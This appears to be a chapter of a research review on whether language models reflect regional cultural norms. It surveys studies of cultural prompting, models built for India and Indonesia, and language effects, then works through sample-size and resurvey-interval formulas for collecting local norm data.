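Language models seem to contain a fair amount of information about the norms of other societies. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the similarity between models' internal representations of 43 countries with the similarity between the World Values Survey answers of people in those countries. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, whereas geographical distance alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey. Models have therefore learned something about which societies resemble each other, though this is far from full knowledge of local norms.

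One explanation for why models don't always use it comes from *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2025). The researchers gave models moral scenarios from ETHICS, the dataset annotated by Americans, Canadians and Britons, and recorded the numbers that each model computes internally as it processes the text. They then used a simple classifier to find the direction in the space of those numbers that best separated right acts from wrong ones. This let them measure how far any other sentence pointed in that direction, or roughly how ethical it looked by the standards of ETHICS.

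One study tested 12 fairly small open models on 1,818 short scenarios, mostly about etiquette, from 75 countries. Most of the models tended to reject locally acceptable acts that pointed away from the ethical direction, and to approve of locally unacceptable acts that pointed towards it. In the paper's illustration, a model is asked how Polish people greet each other. The correct answer is that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact, but the model answers that they smile warmly and maintain eye contact, as a friendly American might.

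The effect was generally stronger in models that had received extra training to follow instructions and match human preferences. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the correlation between an acceptable act's ethical score and the model's tendency to reject it was −0.64 with this training and −0.40 without it. The effect was weak or absent in Google's Gemma 2 models. Acceptable norms from South Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest ethical scores, and those from North America, Europe and Central Asia had the highest.

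The direction may simply represent approval, which would explain why it agrees with the models' verdicts. Consistent with this, when the researchers pushed a Llama 2 model's internal state in the ethical direction, the model wrongly rejected fewer norms but wrongly accepted more. Its overall accuracy did improve, though. The regional pattern is a concern whatever the direction represents. The prompts avoided identifying the culture, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models would do better if a user said where she was.

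*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a model doesn't know a norm or fails to apply it. In one scenario, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's dinner, and the model must judge whether this is acceptable. One version of the question specifies only that the dinner is in India, another adds that people there respect hygiene in dining, and a third replaces the country with the rule that people avoid eating with the left hand. If a model fails only when the rule isn't stated, it probably hasn't learned the rule, but if it fails even when the rule is stated, it has some other problem.

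All 12 models in that study did better on American scenarios than on Indian ones, even in the version that stated the rule, so ignorance of Indian customs can't be the whole explanation. But nobody matched the two sets of scenarios for difficulty, so some of the gap may exist because the Indian ones were harder.

### Models built for India and Indonesia

Several countries now have language models trained specially on local text. Agarwal and colleagues compared six models built for India with six global ones, including GPT-4o. When the models answered without special prompting, the United States was closer to India on the cultural map than any of the Indian models were, so an average American's answers to those ten questions would have predicted Indian answers better than the Indian models did. Under some prompts, Sarvam-M, the best of the Indian models, was closer to India than the United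 States is. But Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built from, was closer still, so the Indian training probably wasn't the reason.

The researchers also picked 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and scored each model $m$ on

$$\frac{\mathrm{Sim}(m,\text{India})-\mathrm{Sim}(m,\text{US})}{1-\mathrm{Sim}(\text{India},\text{US})},$$

where Sim is the similarity between two sets of answers and equals 1 when they are identical. A model that answers exactly as Americans do scores −1, and one that answers exactly as Indians do scores 1. Sarvam-M averaged about −0.22, and no model leaned significantly towards India. Some of the Indian models scored close to zero, which looks like neutrality. But a model that resembles neither country would also score about zero, so this measure can't distinguish balance from plain inaccuracy.

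Training on Indian data also did not reliably add knowledge of Indian culture. On multiple-choice questions about it, Sarvam-M got 79% right, while its base model, Mistral 3.1, got 81%. Another Indian model, Gajendra, got 45%, compared with 57% for its base model, Llama 2. The researchers could compare four Indian models with their base models, and only one had improved, from 50% to 53%. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text that reflects Indian culture, especially in pre-training. Most of these models are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about this way of adapting a model than about what the largest models know.

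Results from Indonesia are slightly more encouraging. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 1,834 dilemmas drawn from Indonesian news and sorted by the five principles of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology: religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. GPT-4o wrote each question and its four possible answers, native speakers checked them, and five Indonesians each chose the answer they preferred. A model's score on a question is the share of those five who chose the model's answer.

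Because people disagreed so much, even a model that always picked the most popular answer would score only 0.616. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.515, which is 84% of that maximum. Sahabat-AI, a model trained further on Indonesian text, scored 0.490, compared with 0.484 for the Gemma 2 model it was built from. A larger model adapted for Southeast Asia scored 0.508, compared with 0.506 for its base model. Both adaptations helped slightly, but a developer could gain more by switching to a bigger general model.

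### Asking a model to answer as someone else

In cultural prompting, the developer tells the model to answer as a person from a named society would. This takes far fewer resources than training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test by Tao and colleagues, in which cultural prompting brought later GPT versions closer to people's survey answers in 71–81% of countries. It did not remove the models' underlying lean towards the West.

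Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, measured how much closer a model's answers come to a country's when the prompt names that country. They gave eight models a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, first with no country named and then with prompts for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. The answers produce scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and the researchers added up the differences between each model's scores and each country's. Seven of the eight models moved closer to the countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell about 24%, from 1,037 to 792 (the paper reports 31% because it divides by the smaller, final distance). Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six countries.

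The results also varied widely by country. Across all eight models, prompting reduced the distance to India by 22% and to Japan by 19%, but increased the distance to Iran by about 4% and to France by 14%. Every model prompted to answer as a French person ended up closer to the United States than to France. The questions are about work, national pride and free time rather than right and wrong, so the percentages may not apply to moral norms. But they show that prompting a model with a country's name can move its answers further from that country's.

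Telling the models built for India to answer as an average Indian moved them only 6% closer to India on the cultural map, compared with 20% for the global models, and made almost no difference on the 94 opinion questions. In Indonesia, an instruction to answer as a citizen guided by Pancasila lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.515 to 0.503 but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.425 to 0.504. A developer would have to test the instruction on each model before relying on it.

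Newer models do clearly better on the cultural map. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. They named a country and asked each model to estimate how people there would divide among the possible survey answers. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions. Part of the improvement over earlier results may come from asking for an estimate instead of a role-play.

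Time was a bigger problem for the models, whose picture of a country tended to be several years out of date, even compared with the latest survey. When Daryani and colleagues named particular years, the models captured only part of the actual change, showed change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced a reversal in a country's trend. The Global Study of Everyday Norms found that some norms shift considerably in 20 years, so an agent that relies on a model's general knowledge may follow norms that people have partly abandoned.

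### Why the local language isn't enough

Spanish alone doesn't show whether a user lives in Madrid or Lima, and even for a language spoken mainly in one country, there is little good evidence that models adopt local values when users write in it. Agarwal and colleagues found that asking the cultural-map questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India, but mainly because it moved them closer to the United States, which lies in the same direction. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites a comparison in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese in which a model's multilingual ability was not consistently related to its match with survey answers. The developer's nationality is no better a guide to a model's values. In Luther and Brown's tests, the models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were the furthest from China before prompting.

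Language does change a model's verdicts, however. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, describe a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. To find out why, the researchers separately varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the model's written reasoning. They tested nine models in all four combinations of English and Chinese, on 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese ones.

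On the Reddit dilemmas, switching the language a model reasoned in changed how often it found the narrator at fault by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while switching the language of the dilemma changed it by 3.5. The Chinese dilemmas gave almost the same results. The models mostly became more lenient in Chinese, but the relative weight they gave to concerns such as harm and loyalty hardly changed. Some of the effect may come from cultural prompting rather than language, because the researchers got models to reason in Chinese by telling them they were native Chinese speakers.

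Li and colleagues tested whether models are consistent, not whether they agree with Chinese people, but their figures give some indication of agreement. The human labels put the narrator at fault in half of the Chinese dilemmas, while the models did so only about 30% of the time. Working in Chinese made most models more lenient, which moved their overall rate further from the Chinese labels. Those labels don't come from a representative sample, but this shift is the opposite of what we would expect if writing in Chinese gave a model Chinese standards.

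### One answer for a whole society

A model can also know a country's most common view and treat it as everyone's. The most extreme example in *Fluent but Foreign* is a question about whether military rule would be a good way to govern. Of the Indian respondents, 53% called it good, 28% called it bad and the rest refused to answer. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", and Llama 3.1 put 99%. Both models disagreed with most Indian respondents, and their answers were also far more one-sided than those of Americans, 63% of whom chose "very bad". The models were giving their own answers, not estimating public opinion, so these figures show how one-sided their default answers are but not what they would predict about Indians.

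The Indonesian dilemmas show the same pattern in a milder form. From the respondents' reported level of agreement, we estimate that two Indonesians chose the same answer only about 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a typical respondent more often, about 52% of the time, because it tended to choose the most popular answer.

When Supryadi and colleagues removed the answer options and let models write their own solutions, most models proposed collaboration, often in more than 75% of cases. People's choices were spread more evenly over compromise, avoidance, firmness and giving way. But people had to choose from four fixed answers, which usually represented four different approaches, so they couldn't favour collaboration as freely as the models could.

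Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared morals written by readers and models instead of using fixed answers. They translated summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, each into 14 languages, and collected 588 morals from readers in the matching countries. They then asked seven models to write morals for the same summaries as a native speaker from each country would. The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled a typical reader's more closely than those of two readers from the same country resembled each other. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

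Most of the variety missing from the models' morals is probably individual rather than cultural. On a measure where identical morals score 1, those of two people writing in different languages scored about 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which was not quite statistically significant. The human morals therefore differed little between cultures. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those written by people from their own country.

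Whether this uniformity is a problem depends on the agent's job. Under the error formula for regional transfer, an agent can do no better than match the local majority, so a model that always gives the most popular Indonesian answer is ideal. The uniformity becomes a problem when the agent deals with an identifiable group whose norms differ from the national majority's, such as a religious minority with its own food rules.

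### Are the scores reliable?

Critics of these tests object that a model's answers depend on how the researcher words the question. This was true of early models. In *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a Google model from 2022 gives different answers about family depending on whether the question uses "important" or "unimportant". Ramezani and Xu (2023) got substantially worse results when they reworded their prompts to say what people in a country believe.

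Better methods have dealt with much of this instability. Agarwal and colleagues presented the options in up to 24 different orders and averaged the results. Daryani and colleagues asked each model ten times for a full breakdown of a country's answers. They also cite a test in which breakdowns from differently worded prompts correlated above 0.96. Instability is therefore a good reason to distrust a single answer to a single question, but not to dismiss the better recent studies.

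However, a model may get a stable score by memorising a country's published survey averages without learning the norms behind them. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, although its ratings didn't match the published ones. Memorised averages would not help a robot waiter in a situation the survey didn't cover. Surveys also have gaps where outside knowledge is weakest. Daryani and colleagues note that missing answers are concentrated on sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

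The more serious objection is that a model's answers may not predict its actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, summarise earlier research as finding a systematic gap between the values models express and how they behave. People have this gap too, but researchers can check a survey of people against centuries of observed behaviour, and a new model has no such record.

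Of these studies, *Fluent but Foreign* comes closest to testing behaviour. It had 115 Indians write short pieces about subjects such as their favourite festival and food, most of them with automatic suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or more exotic, which fits the models' survey results. But suggesting words for an essay about food involves few moral decisions. A developer would still need people in Jakarta to judge whether a robot waiter's behaviour is offensive there.

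## How many people and situations must a regional sample cover?

A developer who wants people in Jakarta to judge a robot waiter has to decide whom to ask, how many people to ask, and which situations to ask about. The choice of whom to ask affects the other two, because Jakarta's residents, Indonesians as a whole, and restaurant customers are different populations that may not agree.

### How much do people differ within one country?

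*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that measured values with Geert Hofstede's framework or a similar one. The studies covered four values, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power, across 32 countries and groups of countries. Only 16–21% of the variation was between countries, and the rest was within them. Occupation, sorted into just seven types, accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

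Each data point in that analysis was the average of a group of respondents. Averaging hides differences between individuals, so countries would probably account for even less of the variation in individual answers. Hofstede's own estimate, which Taras and colleagues quote, was 4.2%. But some of the variation within countries must come from studies that recruited different kinds of people or used different questionnaires.

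Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three large datasets of individuals, including World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity, roughly obeying rules and not upsetting others, looked like a good candidate for a value that defines a culture. This mildly supports collecting national data about manners, though how much people care about obeying rules differs from what the rules are.

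A small difference between countries can still matter a great deal to an agent that has to pick one action. As an illustration, take two countries of equal size in which shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of people approve of an act, with an average of $\bar p$. The share of all variation that lies between the countries is

$$\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

If 45% of people approve in one country and 55% in the other, the majority verdict is reversed, yet only 1% of the variation is between the countries. Even with 30% and 70%, which most people would call a stark difference, only 16% is between them. National samples can therefore still be useful when 80% of variation is within countries, but a developer needs many people from each country, because any one person is a poor guide to the majority.

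Researchers have also built an index of cultural distance on this idea by adapting a measure of genetic distance between populations. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* describes the index, which uses World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 85 countries. The home countries of one group of international business students ranged in distance from the United States from 0.025 to 0.192. Suppose we read these numbers as the share of variation in answers that lies between the two countries, and imagine a question with two possible answers on which the countries together split evenly. For the nearest country, about 42% of people in one country and 58% in the other would give the same answer, and for the furthest, about 28% and 72% would.

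Whether a developer should also sample smaller groups separately depends on the country. *The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2018) used surveys from 1972 to 2016 to compare Americans grouped in 11 ways, such as by religion, income, education and region. Americans disagreed widely about values, but the differences between the groups were extremely small. Other countries may have sharper internal divisions. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* applies the same kind of index to groups within 95 countries and finds that greater cultural distance between a country's regions is associated with more conflict. Treating a sharply divided country as one region is risky because the agent would be taking sides in an existing dispute.

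### Four Asian communities

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tried to work out what a sample of a culture should contain. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each. The researchers accepted people whose answers about nationality, length of residence, main language, family background and self-described identity, taken together, consistently showed a lasting tie to the community. From the eligible applicants, they chose a spread of ages, genders and, depending on the country, regions or ethnic groups. They wanted to include the main sources of disagreement and did not claim to match national populations exactly. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded some older people.

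Yao and colleagues compared groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, for ten basic values such as security and tradition. Communities differed from each other by 0.354 on average, and demographic groups within the same community differed by 0.306. The researchers conclude that a sample must come from the right community and include a broad range of its members, because leaving out some groups shifts the estimates nearly as much as sampling another culture.

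The second half of that conclusion may be too strong, because small groups differ by chance. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.9. Two random groups of 30 from the same population would then differ by about 0.19 on average, compared with 0.08 for two groups of 150. If a community's 150 participants come from five geographic regions, as in China, each region has about 30 people. Much of the 0.306 could therefore be chance variation, which would make these results easier to reconcile with Desmet and Wacziarg's.

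The researchers also drew random subsets of 20% to 80% of each community's participants, and found that these were closer to the full sample than other cultures or single demographic groups were. This supports recruiting broadly, but it doesn't show that 150 people are enough, because each subset is drawn from the sample it is compared with. If a community splits evenly on a question, a random 120 of 150 participants will typically be within about 2 percentage points of the full sample, while the full sample will typically be about 4 points from the community's true figure. The test also used only one random draw of each size.

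A short values questionnaire is a poor substitute for asking individuals about specific situations. Yao and colleagues had each participant complete a 21-item values questionnaire, then rank the values that should guide an answer to concrete questions, such as whether neighbours should press each other to use less air conditioning in a heatwave. When two values competed in a situation, the questionnaire correctly predicted which one the participant ranked higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

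One reason is that priorities depend on the subject. Participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and social justice but far below it in questions about personal life choices, so even a much better questionnaire could not produce one ranking that fits both. Some of the failure may also come from measurement, since the questionnaire's 21 items give only about two per value, and the researchers used a language model to sort participants' situational values into the ten categories. Abstract values are more useful at the level of whole societies. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, they predicted a society's overall permissiveness fairly well.

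Researchers must also decide whether to ask people what they think or what they believe their community expects. Yao and colleagues asked both and got similar but distinct results. If a norm is a shared expectation, the second question seems the right one. It is also efficient, because each respondent reports on many others. But people may repeat stereotypes or describe expectations that most of their neighbours have privately dropped, and a customer who takes offence at the robot is acting on their own opinion. Asking both questions takes little more effort than asking one, and a large gap between the answers would be an early sign that a norm is about to change.

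### How many people for one norm?

The calculations from here on are illustrations based on standard sampling formulas, and they assume a random sample. To estimate the share $p$ of people who approve of an act to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

people. The worst case is an even split. With $p=0.5$ and a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is 385. The size of the country hardly matters, so 385 people are about as informative for Indonesia as for Singapore.

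An agent that follows the majority needs to know which side the majority is on, which can be easier or harder than estimating its exact size. Suppose a researcher tests whether opinion differs from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real majority (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of people needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

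| Size of local majority | People needed | Accuracy lost on the case if the agent sides with the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,620 | 2 points |
| 55% | 783 | 10 points |
| 60% | 194 | 20 points |
| 70% | 47 | 40 points |
| 80% | 20 | 60 points |

A survey of about half as many people, such as 385, would detect a 55% majority only about half the time.

The last column uses the earlier formula for excess risk. Small majorities require the largest samples to detect and matter least, so a developer with limited funds can reasonably give up on detecting 51% majorities. A sample of twenty people could reveal that a robot is offending four customers in five. But if the minority would be deeply hurt and the majority only mildly inconvenienced, the developer needs to know how strongly people feel as well as how many approve.

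Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. For averages, the number needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the groups' averages and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard deviations. For the two groups in the cooking game, with averages of 0.24 and 0.14 onions per soup and standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, the formula gives about 97 people per group. Oliveira and colleagues had 110 and 190, so their study was large enough for the one difference it set out to detect, but it would have been too small for a difference half that size, which takes four times as many people.

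### From one norm to thousands

A robot waiter needs to know many norms. The everyday-norms survey covered 150 situated norms. At 385 ratings per norm, covering them all would take 57,750 ratings for one society and about 5.2 million for 90 societies. Detecting 55% majorities with 80% power would take about twice as many ratings.

The actual survey was much smaller. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports an average of 5,560 ratings per norm worldwide, or about 62 per society across all 90. (The figure is nearer 54 in the 71 societies of the main analysis, which had fewer participants each.) With 62 ratings, the margin of error for a share is about 12 percentage points, and a researcher can reliably detect only majorities of about two thirds or more. This was adequate for finding patterns across many norms and societies, which was the survey's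 purpose. It is less adequate for setting a robot's rules in one country, except on norms where people there largely agree.

One person can rate many norms, so 57,750 ratings don't require 57,750 people. The survey's participants each rated about 33 of the 150 norms. At that rate, 385 ratings per norm would take 1,750 people per society, while the survey averaged 282. Fewer people would be needed if each rated more norms, but the researchers limited the ratings per person to avoid tiring participants, and bored people give careless answers.

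Several complications push the total up. If four groups in a society may have different norms, each needs its own 385 people. Surveyors also often save on travel by interviewing several people in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to think alike. If they interview $m$ people in each place, the sample has to grow by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar neighbours' answers are. With 20 interviews per neighbourhood and $\rho=0.05$, the factor is 1.95, so a researcher needs 751 people to get the precision of 385 chosen independently.

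Added context increases the number of cases more than any other complication, because each yes-or-no detail doubles it. For example, people may judge an act differently depending on whether a man or a woman does it, or whether children are watching. The everyday-norms survey included five extra contexts describing the people involved, such as the gender of the person acting, but the researchers left these out of their analysis of situations.

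| What the sample covers | Ratings per society |
|---|---|
| 150 norms, one population, independent respondents | 57,750 |
| Four separate groups | 231,000 |
| Interviews grouped by neighbourhood | 450,450 |
| One extra yes-or-no detail in every situation | 900,900 |
| Three extra details | 3,603,600 |

Each row adds to the one before it. Nobody is likely to collect 3.6 million ratings for every country, and even that many would leave out most of what happens in a restaurant. No developer could afford to treat every situation as a separate question.

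Re3Culture has over 6,000 answers to situated questions, but they are spread across 145 subtopics, with about ten answers per subtopic in each community. These answers are useful for learning what kinds of reasons people give, but there are far too few to establish the majority view on most individual questions.

### Learning many norms from the same answers

A model doesn't need data on every situation if it assumes that situations have features in common. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to data from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. Its model describes each outcome with 18 features, such as the number of old people or doctors it would save, and gives each player a weight for each feature. It adds up the weighted features for each outcome and converts the difference between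 the two totals into a probability that the player will choose to swerve. Every answer helps to estimate the same 18 weights, so the model can make predictions about combinations of characters that nobody has judged.

The model also shares information between people. It assumes that each player's weights vary around their group's weights, and that some weights tend to go together. For example, someone who strongly favours saving babies probably favours saving pregnant women too. When the model has only a few answers from a player, it relies mostly on the group, then relies more on the player's own answers as it gets more of them.

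Kim and colleagues tested this with groups of 4 to 128 players, training a model on eight of each player's judgments and predicting the other five. The model's accuracy kept improving as the group grew. A version that modeled each player separately did not improve, because it couldn't use other players' answers. The largest group supplied only 1,024 training judgments, far fewer than the totals above. The test shows that some people's answers can help predict other people's. However, the researchers drew players from the whole website and treated them as one group, so it doesn't show that data from one country can help predict judgments in another.

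The same mathematics does apply to countries. Suppose $n$ local people answer a question and a share $\bar y$ of them approve, while the average in similar regions is $\mu$. A simple way to combine them is

$$\hat p=\frac{n\bar y+k\mu}{n+k},\qquad k=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual answers (0.25 for an even split) and $\tau$ is how far regions typically differ from their shared average. The neighbouring regions are then worth $k$ local answers. If regions typically differ by 5 percentage points, $k$ is 100, and 285 local people do the work of 385. If they differ by 10 points, $k$ is 25, and if they differ by 20 points, it is about 6. As in Chen and Feng's theorem, the value of outside data has a ceiling, however much of it there is.

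Borrowing can also erase the differences the developer is trying to find. If 40% of 60 local people approve of an act, the neighbours' average is 60%, and $k$ is 100, the combined estimate is 52.5%, and the agent adopts the neighbours' verdict. This is reasonable if regions stay within a few points of each other, but not for a norm with its own local history. Models based on general features have the same weakness. Someone could know exactly how much Sri Lankans mind vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour and still not guess that eating with the left hand counts as offensive. Information-sharing models can therefore save the most local data collection on norms that follow a general pattern, but developers still need to ask local people about the exceptions.

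Multilevel regression with poststratification uses the same kind of sharing to correct a lopsided sample. Researchers fit a model that predicts answers from characteristics such as age, education and district, with estimates for small groups drawing partly on data from similar groups. They then weight the predictions by each group's share of the census population. Suppose 60% of people under 30 approve of an act and 40% of older people do. If 70% of the sample is under 30, raw approval is 54%. If only 30% of the population is under 30, the corrected figure is 46%, so most people don't approve. A survey with many students, such as the Global Study of Everyday Norms, could benefit from this correction. But the method assumes that the older people who answered resemble those who didn't, and the few pensioners who take an online survey may differ from other pensioners.

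Language models can simulate missing respondents, but they work worst for the people a survey is already most likely to miss. When Yao and colleagues used cultural prompting, or told models to answer as individuals with given characteristics, the models' answers to the basic-values questionnaire moved closer to people's. However, the simulated people varied less than real ones, and they generally matched people aged 18 to 44 better than those over 45. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

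### Choosing what to ask

A developer can ask fewer people about norms that have a clear majority. A first round of 50 ratings for each of 150 norms takes 7,500 ratings, which is enough to detect most majorities of 70% or more. If 120 norms turn out to be that clear, the developer can collect another 335 ratings for each of the other 30. The total is 17,550 ratings, less than a third of the original 57,750.

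Existing data can narrow the list further, since verdicts are most likely to reverse for acts whose worldwide average is near the line between acceptable and unacceptable. How often the agent will face a situation matters too. For example, a waiter robot may encounter a hundred disputes over a bill for every funeral party.

People's hesitation may also help identify close cases. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American players, Kim and colleagues found that people took longer over dilemmas whose answers were hard to predict with the researchers' model. Response times are free to record, so a researcher could use them to decide which norms need more respondents. They are a rough signal, though, because a badly worded question can also slow people down.

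Outsiders may not know which situations are sensitive, so Yao and colleagues had participants pick them. Participants could answer a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 on each of importance in their culture, distinctiveness and realism. Singaporeans chose questions about religion and politics more often than the four-country average, by about two percentage points each, and Chinese participants chose more questions about family. The four communities chose the topic of arts and traditions at similar rates but differed significantly in which subtopics they chose.

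The weak point is how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if language models gave different answers to it for different cultures. If the models wrongly gave the same answer for two societies, the researchers could drop the question before anyone local saw it. This is most likely to happen with the least-known norms. A developer could reduce the problem by also asking local people to describe, in their own words, what a foreign visitor is likely to get wrong.

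If questions are chosen because societies answer them differently, the answers will exaggerate how much those societies differ overall, so a developer shouldn't use them to estimate how often an imported agent makes mistakes. That estimate requires a random sample of the situations the agent encounters.

The amount of data needed also depends on how the question is asked. Chatbot companies already collect huge numbers of ratings in which users choose between two answers, but these contain little moral information. Yao and colleagues examined 775 earlier conversations about values or controversial subjects in which people had explained their choices. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. At that rate, a developer would need about 3,400 such conversations to get 385 choices in which people mentioned values, before sorting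 them by situation. Asking people directly whether an act is acceptable is far more efficient.

### How often must researchers ask again?

If opinion changes steadily at a rate $r$ per year and the developer can tolerate an error of $d$, the data lasts for

$$T=\frac{d}{r}$$

years. Suppose the developer tolerates a drift of 0.1 on the six-step scale of appropriateness. The average rating for crying rose by about 0.028 a year, so data about crying would last between three and four years. Data about flirting would last about six years, and data about kissing nearly 30. For bargaining, a typical society's rating changed by about 0.36 over the 20 years, in one direction or the other, so local data would last between five and six years.

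An agent that follows the majority becomes outdated on a norm when the majority switches sides. If approval falls by 1.25 percentage points a year, a 55% majority lasts four years and an 80% majority lasts 24. A developer can therefore leave norms with large majorities alone for a long time and check those with narrow majorities more often. Checking a narrow one slightly late does little harm, because the agent loses little accuracy just after the majority switches.

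With a fixed budget, a developer can hold small surveys often or large ones rarely. Small surveys have more random error, and data from large ones has more time to go out of date. Suppose the budget pays for $B$ answers a year about a norm, so that a survey every $T$ years can include $BT$ people. Just before each new survey, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{BT}+(rT)^2,$$

which is smallest when

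$$T=\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2Br^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If surveys can collect an average of 100 answers a year, the population is evenly split and opinion shifts by 1.25 percentage points a year, the best plan is to ask 200 people every two years. Canadians' average acceptance of homosexuality, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, changed at about that pace between 2000 and 2020. If opinion changes a tenth as fast, the best interval between surveys is a little over nine years.

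These intervals work only if norms change steadily, but a scandal, a new law or an epidemic could shift a norm within months. Repeating a few questions every year would help detect only large shifts. To detect a move from 45% to 55% approval with 80% power, a researcher needs about 390 people in each of the two surveys. Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many. A smaller yearly sample could still detect sudden changes if it covered many norms, since an event that changes how people feel about shaking hands will probably also change how they feel about hugging, sharing food and standing close to strangers.

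## How much regional data has improved models in training experiments?

Sampling formulas give the number of people a researcher must ask about a region's norms, but not how much a model improves when it is trained on their answers. Several teams have tested this, mostly by fine-tuning language models on the World Values Survey and comparing the models' answers with people's.

In 2024, Cheng Li and colleagues introduced CultureLLM, an early method for training models on a culture's survey results. The developer selects some survey questions, works out target answers from the culture's overall results, and automatically rewords the questions to produce more training examples. This costs little because it requires no new interviews. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the method made models better at tasks such as detecting offensive language.

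A later test was less encouraging. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, used the same approach to make German and Mexican versions of six open models. They had to rebuild the Mexican training data, because CultureLLM's Spanish version had pooled Mexicans with Argentines. They then had each model answer four new questions, about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust, as people of various countries, ages and levels of education. Their score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

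$$\text{PFS}=(S_{\text{acc}}\cdot S_{\text{adapt}}\cdot S_{\text{struct}})^{1/3}.$$

$S_{\text{acc}}$ measures how close the model comes to each group's answers, $S_{\text{adapt}}$ measures whether its groups differ from each other by about the right amount, and $S_{\text{struct}}$ measures whether the right groups differ. The average score fell slightly, by 0.024 after German training and by 0.014 after Mexican training. One part near zero pulls down the whole score, but the researchers also found no average improvement when they combined the parts in other ways.

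The Mexican training moved the models' average answers about 0.04 closer to Mexico's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models gave full answers, however, the German training moved their averages 0.09 further from Germany's. Even before training, the models were no more accurate in 157 of 164 tests than giving every group the survey's overall average.

### Training on individual answers

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models on the answers of individual people from 14 countries, using between 1,410 examples (China) and 1,860 (Morocco) per country. These totals overstate the amount of information because the researchers wrote each question in three ways. Each country's data came from 20 people who answered up to 31 questions, so the 1,860 Moroccan examples contain 620 separate answers. With 20 people per question, a researcher can reliably detect only majorities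 of about 80% or more.

All six models improved, by between about 2 and 12 points on a scale where 100 means matching every respondent exactly. But the test used other people's answers to the same 31 questions, so it shows that models can learn a country's answers to particular questions but gives little evidence of how well they would predict answers to new ones. When Ramezani and Xu left whole topics out of their training data, the benefit was much smaller.

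The researchers also measured how much the answers of simulated people from different countries differed. Real people's answers scored 37.9 on this measure. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 after it. On a question about how much people trust foreigners, nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time, though 53.8% of people had chosen "trust somewhat".

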